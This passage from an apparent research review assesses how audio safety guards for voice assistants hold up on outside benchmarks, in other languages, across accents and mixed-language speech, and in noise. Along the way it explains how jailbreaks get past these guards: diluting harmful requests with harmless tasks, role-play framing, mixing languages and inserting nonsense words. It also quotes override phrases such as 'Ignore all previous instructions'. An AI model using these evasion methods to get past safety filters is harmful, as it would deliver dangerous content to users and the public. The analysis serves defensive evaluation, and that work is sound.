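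The plain requests are the closest thing to a direct comparison with the developers' test. Feng and colleagues did not publish a miss rate for the guard, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. With the guard on, 87 of the 200 plain requests met with a refusal from every model, and the guard itself had blocked 46 per cent of those, or 40 requests. Since a blocked request counts as a refusal for every model, these 40 must be all the requests that the guard blocked. Four of the models refused no more than 10 of the 100 harmless requests on their own, and the guard added between 13 and 17 refusals to each. So about 15 of the 40 blocked requests were harmless, and about 25 were harmful:

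| Test of VoiceSHIELD-Small | Miss rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' studio clips | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| Plain JailbreakBench requests (estimated) | about 75 | about 15 |

This guard flagged 25 per cent of harmful clips and 15 per cent of harmless ones, so it was only modestly better than random flagging, which would flag both equally often. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful requests but also raised more false alarms.

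In VoiceSHIELD-Small's defence, it was built for a narrower set of threats, namely people manipulating a voice assistant or extracting secrets from it. JailbreakBench mostly tests whether an assistant will produce harmful content, and a request for a defamatory article, for example, fits none of the guard's five categories. Many of the 75 or so misses are therefore requests that the guard was never trained to recognise. But a company that installs a detector of "malicious speech" may well expect it to cover such requests, and could not learn of the gap from the 99.16 per cent figure.

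### Why the guard caught one attack and missed another

The narrower training also explains the guard's success against literal attacks. In their rewriting instructions, Feng and colleagues asked for language that overrides the assistant's instructions and suppresses refusals. Prompt injections in the guard's training data use similar language ("Ignore all previous instructions..."), so the guard could flag the added orders without detecting the harm in the request itself. The guard's results on narrative framing fall in between, perhaps because telling an assistant to stay in character resembles telling it that it is now in developer mode.

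The synthetic voice is unlikely to be the main problem, because the same synthesiser and voice produced all four kinds of clip and the guard still caught nearly every literal attack. Length does not explain the difference either. The literal attacks averaged 23 seconds and the diluted ones 26, both far longer than the 8-second average of the training clips.

Dilution probably works partly because of the averaging. Suppose a fraction *p* of the encoder's vectors comes from the harmful part of a clip and the rest from the harmless part. If $h_m$ and $h_s$ are the averages of the two parts, the average for the whole clip is $h=p\,h_m+(1-p)\,h_s$. With a simple linear score *f*, it follows that

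$$f(h)=p\,f(h_m)+(1-p)\,f(h_s).$$

A plain request has about 14 words and a diluted one about 64, so *p* is about 0.22 if the request keeps its original length. If the harmful part alone would score 3 and the harmless part −2, the whole clip scores 0.22 × 3 − 0.78 × 2 = −0.9, and a guard that blocks anything above zero passes it. In a literal attack, the added words score high too, so the average stays high. This is an approximation, because VoiceSHIELD-Small's classifier is not linear. The harmless tasks in a diluted request also resemble the requests for timers and jokes that the guard learned to treat as safe.

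Some of the diluted requests were recognisable as harmful. When Feng and colleagues removed the guard and told the assistants to refuse harmful spoken requests, the success rate of content dilution fell from 16.5 to 9.3 per cent. But the instruction also raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 17.1 to 46.1 per cent.

The guard raised the benign refusal rate less, to 30.7 per cent, but this is still a large increase for a system whose developers had reported one false alarm in 647 clips. However, the harmless requests in JailbreakBench are designed to resemble the harmful ones, and many touch on drugs, fraud or violence. One example in the judging instructions is a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. Requests for the weather would trigger far fewer alarms, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use is probably well below 15 per cent. The developers' figure of 0.15 per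 cent is no better a guide to that rate, because it was measured largely on requests like "Set a timer for 10 minutes".

### AudioGuard at home and away

Developers can make a similar comparison by testing a guard on their own benchmark and on other people's. Kang and colleagues did this with AudioGuard, which combines a detector of voices and sounds with a transcript guard. The first three rows below are parts of their own benchmark, including one that comes from attempts to misuse ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator.

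| Test set | AudioGuard (%) | Gemini 3 (%) | AudioGuard's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, speech | 83.2 | 35.7 | 47.5 |
| Own benchmark, other sounds | 87.6 | 74.9 | 12.7 |
| Own benchmark, ElevenLabs | 89.0 | 73.2 | 15.8 |
| Nemotron audio set | 91.3 | 90.0 | 1.3 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.3 | 86.2 | 3.1 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 74.3 | 68.0 | 6.3 |
| AdvWave | 95.3 | 90.0 | 5.3 |

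AudioGuard's 47.5-point lead over Gemini 3 comes almost entirely from identifying voices rather than recognising harmful words. For a clip with speech, Kang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it gets both the content and the voice right. The voice may belong to a particular celebrity, a child or an unknown speaker. On content alone, AudioGuard scored 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 scored 93.4. On voice alone, they scored 83.2 and 35.7 per cent, the same as their combined scores.

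AudioGuard's voice detector was trained on labelled recordings of public figures. Gemini 3, a general model from Google, was given only a prompt asking it to name the speaker, and the scoring program required an exact match. AudioGuard had therefore been trained on the taxonomy, unlike its rivals. Its lead is still useful for a voice-cloning service, which needs to recognise celebrities and children, because a general model with a prompt did this badly. But the lead is poor evidence that AudioGuard is better at detecting harmful requests from ordinary callers.

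Kang and colleagues also selected their harmful clips partly by discarding any that standard transcript moderation flagged, which lowers the scores of existing tools by removing cases they handle well. But this filter cannot have lowered Gemini 3's score on the speech clips much, since the model scored 93.4 per cent on content.

AudioGuard's lead on the four outside sets is harder to dismiss, since it came first on every one. But the margins are small, and one of the sets, a collection of attacks that alter the sound wave called AdvWave, is not fully independent because it shares two of AudioGuard's three authors. On Nemotron, AudioGuard has a combined score of 91.3 per cent but a content score of only 86.2, while Gemini 3 has 90.0 and 72.3. If the combined score requires the content to be right, it cannot exceed the content score, so the two sets of results must use different labels or contain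 a mistake. That makes AudioGuard's 1.3-point lead in the combined score too small to rely on.

### Outside tests of other guards

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller GuardReasoner-Omni on 11,024 harmful requests to systems that generate video with sound. Each request combined at least two of text, images, audio and video. The guard caught 85.9 per cent of the direct requests but only 51.0 per cent of the jailbreaks, which disguise their purpose. After studying these weaknesses, Jiang and colleagues designed a rival guard, PerceptGuard, which caught 85.4 per cent of the direct requests and 83.1 per cent of the jailbreaks. It did better only on the disguised attacks, which its designers had set out to catch. PerceptGuard may also have had an advantage because its designers ran the test. The test included no harmless requests, and asking for a violent video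 is a different task from asking a voice assistant a question.

In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a broader test that covers three guards from the case for transfer. They ran the published versions of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, but rebuilt MultiGuard (the later name of Verma and colleagues' OMNIGUARD) on a different underlying model. Their MultiGuard results therefore concern the method more than the original guard.

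Their harmful recordings included the spoken questions from AIAH and the recordings from AJailBench, in which a synthesiser reads out text jailbreaks and a program distorts the sound. To measure false alarms, they used 636 harmless voice questions. They then kept these harmless recordings but replaced the typed text that accompanied them with instructions common in jailbreaks, such as "Follow the instruction in the audio", which left the combination harmless. Finally, they replaced the AIAH and AJailBench recordings with silence of the same length.

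| Guard | AIAH caught (%) | AJailBench caught (%) | Harmless questions flagged (%) | Flagged with jailbreak-style text (%) | Silent clips flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard (rebuilt) | 82 | 100 | 2 | 59 | 84 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 3 billion | 99 | 78 | 23 | 68 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion | 99 | 81 | 37 | 47 | 2 |
| OmniGuard, 3 billion | 91 | 62 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| OmniGuard, 7 billion | 91 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

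The rebuilt MultiGuard caught every AJailBench attack and flagged only 2 per cent of the harmless questions. Across AIAH and AJailBench, however, it flagged about 95 per cent of the original clips and still flagged 84 per cent after they were silenced. Most of its apparent success on these sets therefore did not depend on what the speaker said. The typed text probably explains part of this, since changing only that text raised the false alarm rate from 2 to 59 per cent.

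GuardReasoner-Omni passed the silence test, but its smaller version wrongly flagged 23 per cent of ordinary voice questions and its larger version 37 per cent. Its developers had reported an average F1 of about 86 on audio benchmarks they chose themselves. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and their own list of ten risk categories, rather than the prompt each guard was trained with, which may have caused some of the false alarms. If so, the guard is sensitive to its prompt and would still need careful testing in each new application.

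OmniGuard is the best counterexample to the sceptics' argument. Zhu and colleagues made one of their two purely spoken tests with the same speech-synthesis process that produced training data, which could have inflated its score on that test. Yet in the outside test it caught 91 per cent of the AIAH questions and raised very few false alarms, and changing the typed text barely affected its results. It was weaker on AJailBench, where the larger version caught 60 per cent of attacks. The general model it was built from caught 55 per cent without any training as a guard.

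Wang and colleagues also trained their own guards. For audio, the harmless training examples all came from the same collection as the harmless test questions, and the harmful ones all came from AIAH and AJailBench, though individual training and test examples were kept separate. Training improved MiniCPM-o 4.5, a general model with 9 billion parameters, from 76 to 98 per cent on AIAH and from 26 to 73 per cent on AJailBench. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary voice questions stayed at 1 per cent, but the share of silent clips it flagged rose from zero to 96 per cent. Qwen3-Omni, trained on the same data, scored almost the same on AIAH, at 99 per cent, but flagged only 1 per cent of the silent clips.

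## New languages, accents and mixed-language speech

When a guard trained on English fails on Swahili, the speech recogniser may have transcribed the wrong words, or the classifier may not handle Swahili well enough to judge a correct transcript. Even a classifier that handles Swahili well may miss the harm if its training examples were translated from English and lacked the slang, insults and veiled threats that Swahili speakers use. A better recogniser could fix the first problem, a more multilingual base model the second, and examples collected from speakers of the language the third, but a developer can't tell which is needed from a low score alone.

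### Recognition errors

If a caller asks "How do I make a bomb at home?" and the recogniser writes "balm" instead of "bomb", a text classifier has no reason to flag the transcript, but an assistant that takes sound as input may process the original word and answer the question. Recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Here one word in eight is wrong, a rate of 12.5 per cent, which is close to the 8 to 12 per cent that Ranjan and colleagues give as typical for noisy speech. Writing "in" for "at" would have produced the same rate without hiding the harmful request, so a guard's developer needs to know which words the recogniser gets wrong as well as how many.

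Harmful words may be among the hardest for speech recognisers to transcribe. Gupta, Sharon and colleagues argue in *ADIMA* (2022) that recognisers do badly on swear words because these are rare in training data and people often do not pronounce them clearly or completely. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) transcribed synthetic unsafe dialogues with two versions of Whisper. The error rate varied with the category of unsafe speech, and the smaller version made up to nearly three times as many errors as the larger one. Speech synthesis had added almost no errors to safe dialogues, so the unsafe vocabulary was probably the cause.

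Recognition errors can also cause false alarms. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) reports that commercial recognisers inserted taboo words into transcripts of popular children's videos, in one case transcribing "brave" as "rape".

Correcting the transcripts may not help much if the classifier is weak. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, checked Whisper's transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, the toxicity dataset on which OmniGuard did poorly. They found mistakes in 21 per cent, corrected them by hand and reran three text classifiers. F1 rose only slightly, and the false-alarm rate on clips that mention social groups hardly changed.

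However, this test probably understates the damage. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) selected many of the clips because a text classifier had flagged their transcripts, so a clip was less likely to be included if its offensive word was missing from the transcript. English and Spanish are also among the languages with the most training data.

Speech recognition may matter more in a language with less data. *Multilingual and Multimodal Abuse Detection* (2022) compared classifiers that used either sound or transcripts on recordings from Indian chatrooms. In Hindi, the sound classifier was 79.1 per cent accurate and the transcript classifier 78.9 per cent. In Haryanvi, a close relative of Hindi with far fewer resources, the figures were 79.5 and 69.4 per cent. Poor speech recognition is a likely cause of the gap, but a text classifier unfamiliar with Haryanvi could also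 produce it.

### English training, seventeen languages

Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard, AudioGuard's text classifier, on English alone and measured its F1 in 17 languages. They compared it with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that they had started from. A selection of the results:

| Language | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 | 0.205 |
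| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 | 0.166 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.145 |
| Polish | 0.493 | 0.627 | 0.134 |
| Chinese | 0.462 | 0.621 | 0.159 |
| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 | 0.153 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 | 0.147 |

Training the guard on labelled examples only in English raised F1 in every language. The gain averaged about 0.147 across the other 16 languages, with a range of 0.134 to 0.166, or 72 per cent of the gain in English. The training therefore transferred to other languages but helped English speakers most. The guard still performed worse in Hindi than in English, and the gap in F1 widened from 0.242 to 0.300, although Hindi's score rose slightly as a share of the English score, from 63 to 65 per cent.

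TextGuard's Hindi score is poor. Half of the English collection that Kang and colleagues drew on is harmful. If the same is true of the translated tests, and F1 measures only whether items are correctly classified as safe or unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would score 0.667, which is higher than TextGuard's score in 13 of the 16 other languages. TextGuard is more useful than such a guard if it raises few false alarms, but in that case it must miss many harmful items. If its false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, its scores would imply that it misses about 17 per cent of harmful items in English and 57 per cent in Hindi.

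The original Gemma model had not been trained on Kang and colleagues' categories of harm, so some of the nearly uniform gains may also come from learning the test's definition of unsafe, which helps in any language. The comparison does not include a version of TextGuard trained on Hindi, which would show how much performance is lost by training only on English.

Kang and colleagues put 1,350 English examples through Google Translate for each of the 16 languages and turned the results into synthetic speech, so no real Hindi speakers took part and every harmful request was originally in English. They do not state whether TextGuard received the translations or transcripts of the speech. The test therefore either left out speech recognition errors or included only those the recogniser made on clear synthetic voices.

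Translated training data are popular because labelled harmful data are scarce in most languages. *CREST* (2025), a text guard for 100 languages, was trained on safety data machine-translated into 13 widely used ones, in the hope that each would cover a cluster of similar languages. This may work well for requests such as how to pick a lock, which are phrased similarly everywhere, but it is less suited to abusive language. Gupta and colleagues counted 1,059 different profane words in their Hindi recordings, 820 in Tamil and 690 in Kannada, and translating English sentences is unlikely to produce most of them.

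### Languages kept out of training

Verma and colleagues ran a stricter test with the text version of OMNIGUARD, the classifier that uses a language model's internal representations. They trained it on 37 languages and tested it on 36 others, where it was 81.88 per cent accurate. PolyGuard, a multilingual text guard they fine-tuned on the same 37 languages, was 75.13 per cent accurate.

Twelve of the unseen languages are ciphers, such as base64 or an alphabet shifted by a few letters. Of the 24 that people speak, several have close relatives in the training data. OMNIGUARD's training data included Bosnian, which is closely related to Croatian and Serbian; Swedish, which is closely related to Danish and Norwegian; and Indonesian, which is closely related to Malay. Basque is a harder test because it has no known relatives, but the published average combines its result with those of the other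 unseen languages.

OMNIGUARD's lead also depends on the test set. It beat the fine-tuned PolyGuard by 7 to 14 points on the five sets that appear to contain only harmful requests, but trailed it by about one point on the two that also contain harmless text. OMNIGUARD may therefore have caught more harmful requests in unseen languages partly by raising more false alarms.

The published version of PolyGuard, without the extra fine-tuning, gives a clearer idea of where OMNIGUARD's approach helps:

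| Kind of language | PolyGuard accuracy (%) | OMNIGUARD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, with plentiful data | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Natural, with little data | 79.2 | 85.6 |
| Cipher | 21.3 | 73.1 |

These averages include both languages OMNIGUARD was trained on and unseen ones. They suggest that a developer serving Spanish speakers would do better with a guard trained on extensive multilingual data, while shared representations are more useful for Amharic or Zulu. Most of the test data was again translated from English.

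None of this was speech. OMNIGUARD's audio tests were all in English, so its results in unseen languages apply only to typed text.

### Recordings of real abuse

Datasets of abusive speech contain real voices in many languages, so they can test whether a speech classifier works in a language it was not trained on. But they cover insults, profanity, threats and hate speech, which only partly overlap with the requests that an assistant's guard must catch.

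MuTox, the largest of these datasets, has 20,000 short utterances each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, all labelled by people with native-level knowledge of the language. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of SONAR, a family of encoders that represent speech and text from many languages in a shared space. They trained one version on only English and Spanish and another on all 30 languages, then tested both on the 28 languages other than English and Spanish, using both the audio and Whisper's transcripts. The experiment is close to a direct test of the optimists' argument on natural speech.

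They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also report recall at a threshold where, in most languages, at least 30 per cent of the flagged clips were toxic.

| Input | AUC, English and Spanish training | AUC, all languages | Recall, English and Spanish training (%) | Recall, all languages (%) |
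|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.77 | 0.79 | 43 | 48 |
| Transcript | 0.78 | 0.80 | 42 | 58 |

Training on the other 28 languages raised AUC by only 0.02, so by that measure transfer was almost complete. But the same training raised the transcript classifier's recall from 42 to 58 per cent of toxic clips. AUC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a deployed guard uses one. In Hindi, the sound classifier's AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.83, while its recall doubled from 36 to 72 per cent. The size of the recall gain is uncertain, since recall rose only from 56 to 63 per cent on a smaller Hindi test. Many of the languages have fewer than 150 toxic clips in the main test, and recall in a single language can vary widely. In Turkish, the version trained on English and Spanish caught 13 per cent of toxic clips in one test and 93 per cent in the other.

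Even the classifier trained on all the languages was too inaccurate to block callers automatically. Working from sound alone, it missed about half of the toxic clips at a threshold where up to 70 per cent of its alarms could be false. Similarity to a training language did not guarantee accuracy. Italian is close to Spanish but had the lowest AUC of the 28 languages, at 0.60, and training on Italian raised it only to 0.66.

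Gupta and colleagues found much stronger transfer in ADIMA, a set of 11,775 recordings in ten Indian languages from 6,446 users of ShareChat's public audio chatrooms. A classifier trained on Tamil had an F1 of 83.4 out of 100 on Punjabi, slightly higher than the 82.0 of one trained on Punjabi. One trained on Hindi scored 79.1 on Kannada, compared with 75.4 for one trained on Kannada. Tamil and Kannada belong to a different language family from Punjabi and Hindi, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain results this good.

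They attribute this to the classifiers relying on pitch, intensity and emotion instead of words. Spiesberger, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2024) support this explanation in *Abusive Speech Detection in Indic Languages Using Acoustic Features*, where they separated abusive from harmless clips using only measurements of the sound and the way people spoke. Shouting may sound much the same in Tamil and Punjabi. That helps a chatroom moderator, but a caller can ask an assistant how to poison someone without sounding angry. ADIMA is therefore good evidence that a detector of angry speech transfers between languages, but weak evidence that a detector of dangerous requests does.

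A classifier may need only a little training data in each target language. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024), in *Towards Cross-Lingual Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Settings with Few-Shot Learning*, trained a small network on Whisper's features with 100 ADIMA clips per language. Accuracy ranged from 79 to 85 per cent across the ten languages, similar to what Gupta and colleagues had achieved with about 800 clips per language. All ten languages were in the training data, so the result does not show that the classifier would work in a language it was not trained on.

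### Accents

An accent changes the pronunciation but not the words, so it mainly threatens a transcript guard by causing speech recognition errors. There is little evidence on how accents affect guards, and the published tests of the guards discussed so far do not appear to include miss rates by accent.

Tests of assistants give conflicting results on how much accents matter. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested five assistants with two kinds of synthetic English speech. The average attack success rate was 2.54 per cent with voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean, close to the 2.02 per cent for American English. It was 11.42 per cent when voices built for another language, such as Korean or Arabic, read English text. A Korean synthesiser reading English may produce sounds that no Korean speaker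 of English would make, so the higher figure may reflect poor synthesis as much as accent.

The effect was smaller with real speakers. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native English speakers and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference in five of eight assistants, though the sample was small enough that they could easily have missed a real difference. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave harmless but unrelated replies to non-native speakers, apparently because it had misunderstood them. A guard that misunderstood these speakers could miss a harmful request, and it would not produce a conversational reply that revealed the mistake.

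### Assistants tested in several languages

RedVox and SpeechJBB, two benchmarks from 2026, test assistants rather than guards. They measure how often an assistant, on its own, gives the harmful answers that a guard would have to prevent. The commercial assistants may have had their own filters that the researchers could not switch off.

For RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues asked 52 volunteer researchers to record harmful or stereotyped statements and requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each recording came with a short typed question, such as whether the spoken statement might be true. Only half of the volunteers agreed to publication, so the released part has 26 voices and 3,414 items. GPT-5.5 judged the replies of eight assistants.

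The assistants gave unsafe replies to 5.1 per cent of the English items and 10.0 per cent of those in other languages. Controversial replies, which the judge considered neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, made up 10.3 per cent in English and 13.0 per cent in other languages. The rate of unsafe replies varied more between assistants than between English and other languages, from 1.1 per cent for GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9 per cent for Voxtral, an open model. Voxtral's rate was 28 per cent in French and Spanish, about 15 points higher than in English.

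In roughly three-quarters of the items behind these figures, the harmful content was typed and the audio was only silence or background noise. The overall rates seem to include all of these items, so the doubling outside English must largely reflect how the assistants handled written French or German. However, the assistants gave unsafe or controversial replies most often when the harmful content was spoken. All five languages are European and have plentiful training data, so the gap could be wider in languages with less, such as Swahili or Bengali.

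A harmful request succeeds only if the guard misses it and the assistant then replies unsafely, so the two error rates multiply. Suppose a guard misses 20 per cent of harmful requests in English and 40 per cent in other languages, and the assistant gives unsafe replies at RedVox's average rates of 5.1 per cent in English and 10.0 per cent in other languages. If the requests the guard misses draw unsafe replies as often as other harmful requests do, the attack success rate is 0.20 × 5.1, or about 1 per cent, in English and 0.40 × 10.0, or 4 per cent, in other languages. Even if the guard worked equally well in every language, speakers of other languages would still receive harmful replies at about twice the English rate.

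### Mixed-language speech

Many people switch between languages within a sentence, which is difficult for a speech recogniser that expects one language and for a classifier trained on one at a time. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine assistants on this kind of speech. They translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench into German, French, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o then mixed each pair of languages by replacing about 40 to 60 per cent of the words, and a speech synthesiser read the results aloud. Native speakers checked the translations and the recordings.

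| Harmful requests | Refused (%) | Off-topic reply (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54 | 2.00 | 16.39 |
| English mixed with another language | 79.32 | 3.67 | 17.01 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76 | 9.28 | 20.92 |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference. Mixing two other languages raised the average attack success rate by 4.5 points, and by more for some assistants, such as GPT-4o, whose rate rose from 6.8 to 16.8 per cent. Some of this increase may be because the one-language average includes English, usually the safest of the five languages, and these mixtures do not. A fairer comparison would compare German mixed with Italian with German and Italian separately.

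Mixed-language attacks succeeded more often, and Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that this was not because the assistants misunderstood the speech and so missed the harm. The assistants did understand mixed speech less well. They answered 70.9 per cent of harmless requests in a single language but only 55.7 per cent in mixtures without English, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6 to 16.7 per cent. But the judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply addressed the harmful request, so poorer understanding alone should have made attacks succeed less often. Voxtral also had the highest average attack success rate, 48.3 per cent, although it correctly answered 72.9 per cent of spoken mathematics questions in the five languages.

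This rules out complete misunderstanding as the cause, but partial misunderstanding remains possible. An assistant might follow a request well enough to answer it but miss the nuance that would have triggered a refusal. To explore this, Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted nonsense words around the words that mattered most for safety. When the insertions were half as long as the request, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4 to 24.6 per cent, although the assistants rarely interpreted the nonsense words as harmful.

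These results fit Verma and colleagues' argument that a guard could detect harm in requests that the assistant understands but fails to refuse. But Qwen2.5-Omni gave off-topic replies to 12.5 per cent of harmful requests in language mixtures without English, compared with 1.8 per cent of those in a single language. SALMONN-Guard and Zhu and colleagues' OmniGuard are both built from this model, so they may start with the same difficulty in understanding. The closest to a direct test is Feng and colleagues' experiment with varied voices and languages, but its guard, VoiceSHIELD-Small, was trained only on English.

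Most guards work best in English, so one possible fix is to convert every request to English first. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested a similar approach, instructing the assistants to restate unclear requests in English and check the speaker's intent before answering. Voxtral's attack success rate fell from 48.3 to 21.8 per cent, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 7 to 69 per cent. GPT-4o's attack success rate fell only from 11.1 to 9.7 per cent, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11 to 89 per cent. A separate guard that translates before it classifies might do better than an assistant following a prompt. Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest training guards on multilingual speech.

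## New acoustic environments

A guard that catches a harmful request in a quiet studio may miss the same words, in the same voice, from the back seat of a car. On its way to the guard, speech passes through a room, a microphone and usually a codec, which compresses the sound for storage or transmission. If $x$ is the speech, the guard receives roughly

$$y(t)=C\big[(h*x)(t)+n(t)\big],$$

where $h$ stands for the echoes of the room and the response of the microphone, $n$ for everything else the microphone picks up, and $C$ for the codec.

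Echoes arrive a fraction of a second after the direct sound and fill the gaps between syllables, so a loud vowel can cover the quiet consonant after it. This gets worse as the speaker moves away from the microphone. A cheap microphone weakens some frequencies and distorts loud speech. A traditional telephone line keeps only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the difference between "f" and "s". Internet calls keep a wider range, but *RTCFake* (2026), a dataset of speech sent through platforms such as Zoom, documents that these platforms process the sound in ways outsiders don't know. The processing includes noise suppression, which can delete quiet speech along with the noise.

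Engineers express the level of background noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 5 decibels about three times. A second speaker is often harder for a machine to handle than steady noise, because the two voices share the same frequencies and both contain words. Yang and colleagues trained SALMONN-Guard specifically to handle a second speaker.

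These conditions affect a transcript guard only if they change the transcript. The recogniser may drop words, replace them or merge two people's sentences, and it may insert words that nobody said during stretches of noise or silence. A waveform guard processes the audio directly, so noise and echo shift its features even when a human listener would understand every word, although a good pretrained encoder will ignore part of the change. Most of the clips that VoiceSHIELD-Small missed in its developers' own test were noisy.

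### Short phrases in long clips

Averaging scores across a clip makes a waveform guard more vulnerable to changes in acoustic conditions when the harmful part of the clip is short. Suppose a guard scores each second of a ten-second clip and blocks the clip if the average is above zero. One second contains a harmful phrase and scores 14, while the other nine score −1 each. The average is (14 − 9) / 10 = 0.5, so the guard blocks the clip. If road noise lowers every score by 0.6, the average falls to −0.1 and the guard lets the clip through. If harmful speech filled the clip and every second scored 14, the same noise would lower the average to 13.4, and the guard would still block it.

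The guard could instead block a clip if any single second scores above zero. It would then easily catch the phrase, which scores 13.4, but it would have ten chances to raise a false alarm on every ten-second clip. If each harmless second had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above zero, independently of the others, the guard would flag almost 10 per cent of harmless clips.

### Guards tested with errors and noise

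Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard against transcription errors and noise. Training its text classifier on transcripts with typical recognition errors removed more than a third of its mistakes about content, and helped about equally on the main speech clips and on clips from attempts to misuse ElevenLabs. However, the researchers produced the errors in the test and training transcripts in the same way, by synthesising speech and transcribing it with a recogniser, so the classifier had already trained on errors of that kind.

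To test the effect of noise, they mixed one of ten recordings of background noise into each speech clip, with a random overlap. Answers again had to get both the voice and the content right:

| Model | Clean (%) | With noise (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 79.3 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 35.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 27.4 | −1.5 |

AudioGuard remained far more accurate than the general models in noise, but its accuracy fell the most. Its errors rose by almost a quarter, from 16.8 to 20.7 per cent of clips. The general models had fewer correct answers to lose because they had misidentified the speaker in most clips even without noise. The combined score does not show whether noise affected AudioGuard's recognition of voices or of words, which matters because a guard for ordinary callers mainly needs the words. Kang and colleagues also do not state how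 loud the noise was, so the result could apply to a faint hum or a busy street.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) trained a guard for the company FutureAGI on more varied sound. They synthesised speech from labelled text, using about 200 reference voices and a range of accents, speeds and emotions. They mixed recordings of cafés, traffic and office ventilation into part of this speech, at signal-to-noise ratios from 5 to 20 decibels. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3n, a Google model that accepts sound directly, separately for each of four kinds of harm.

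Their audio tests are spoken versions of their text tests, so the two are roughly comparable. The published F1 scores and item counts imply the following error rates for the version that outputs only a label:

| Kind of harm | Miss rate, text (%) | Miss rate, audio (%) | False-alarm rate, text (%) | False-alarm rate, audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 18 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Private data | 17 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
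| Sexism | 6 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The guard missed more toxic items on audio than on text, whereas for private data it raised many more false alarms, so developers would have to adjust the two thresholds in opposite directions. On toxicity, the original Gemma model's F1 was 13 points lower on audio than on text, and training reduced that gap to 6 points. Avinash and colleagues do not break the results down by noise level, so the remaining gap could come from the noise, the synthetic voices or the model's weaker understanding of speech in general.

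No guard developer appears to have published results on recordings made across a room, over a telephone or in a car. Mixing noise into a clean recording is a limited substitute because it leaves out room echo, the telephone codec and the way people raise their voices in noisy places.

In *AnchorPrompt* (2026), adding reverberation lowered a general audio-language model's accuracy on questions about audio by 7.4 points, but the model gave the same answer as before to only 67.7 per cent of the questions. Many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Reordering the answer options caused similar instability, leaving 69.5 per cent of answers unchanged. If a guard behaved similarly, its overall accuracy could look stable in an echoing room while its verdicts on many individual clips changed.

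### Sound, transcript or both

Noise and echo can damage a transcript, so it might be safer for a guard to hear the recording as well. Amir Ivry and Shinji Watanabe compared the options in *LALM-as-a-Judge*. They made 24,000 unsafe dialogues from 100 safe synthetic ones of three to ten turns. For each, GPT-4o rewrote one turn to make it unsafe, in one of eight categories and at one of five levels of severity. A synthesiser spoke the new turn in the original speaker's voice, and the rest of the dialogue stayed the same. In a check on 160 dialogues, human raters marked 97 per cent of the unsafe ones as unsafe, along with 15 per cent of the safe ones.

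Each judge received the sound, an exact transcript or both, and gave a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Ivry and Watanabe calculated the average drop in score from the safe originals to the unsafe versions at each level of severity, and define sensitivity as the smallest of these averages. A negative value means that, at some level, the judge rated the unsafe dialogues as safer on average than the originals.

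| Judge | Transcript | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

Adding the sound to the transcript raised sensitivity for three judges and lowered it for three. The 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without sound overlap for every judge except Qwen2-Audio, whose sensitivity fell. Qwen2.5-Omni, the base model of SALMONN-Guard, gained the most, but its intervals overlap widely. In slides about the benchmark, Ivry and Watanabe conclude that text can dominate a judgement even when the sound is available.

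None of these models was trained as a guard, and a guard trained on speech might make better use of the sound. The figures are also less reliable than they appear, because the same paper gives Qwen2-Audio a sensitivity of 0.231 with both inputs on the full set of dialogues, compared with −0.114 in the table.

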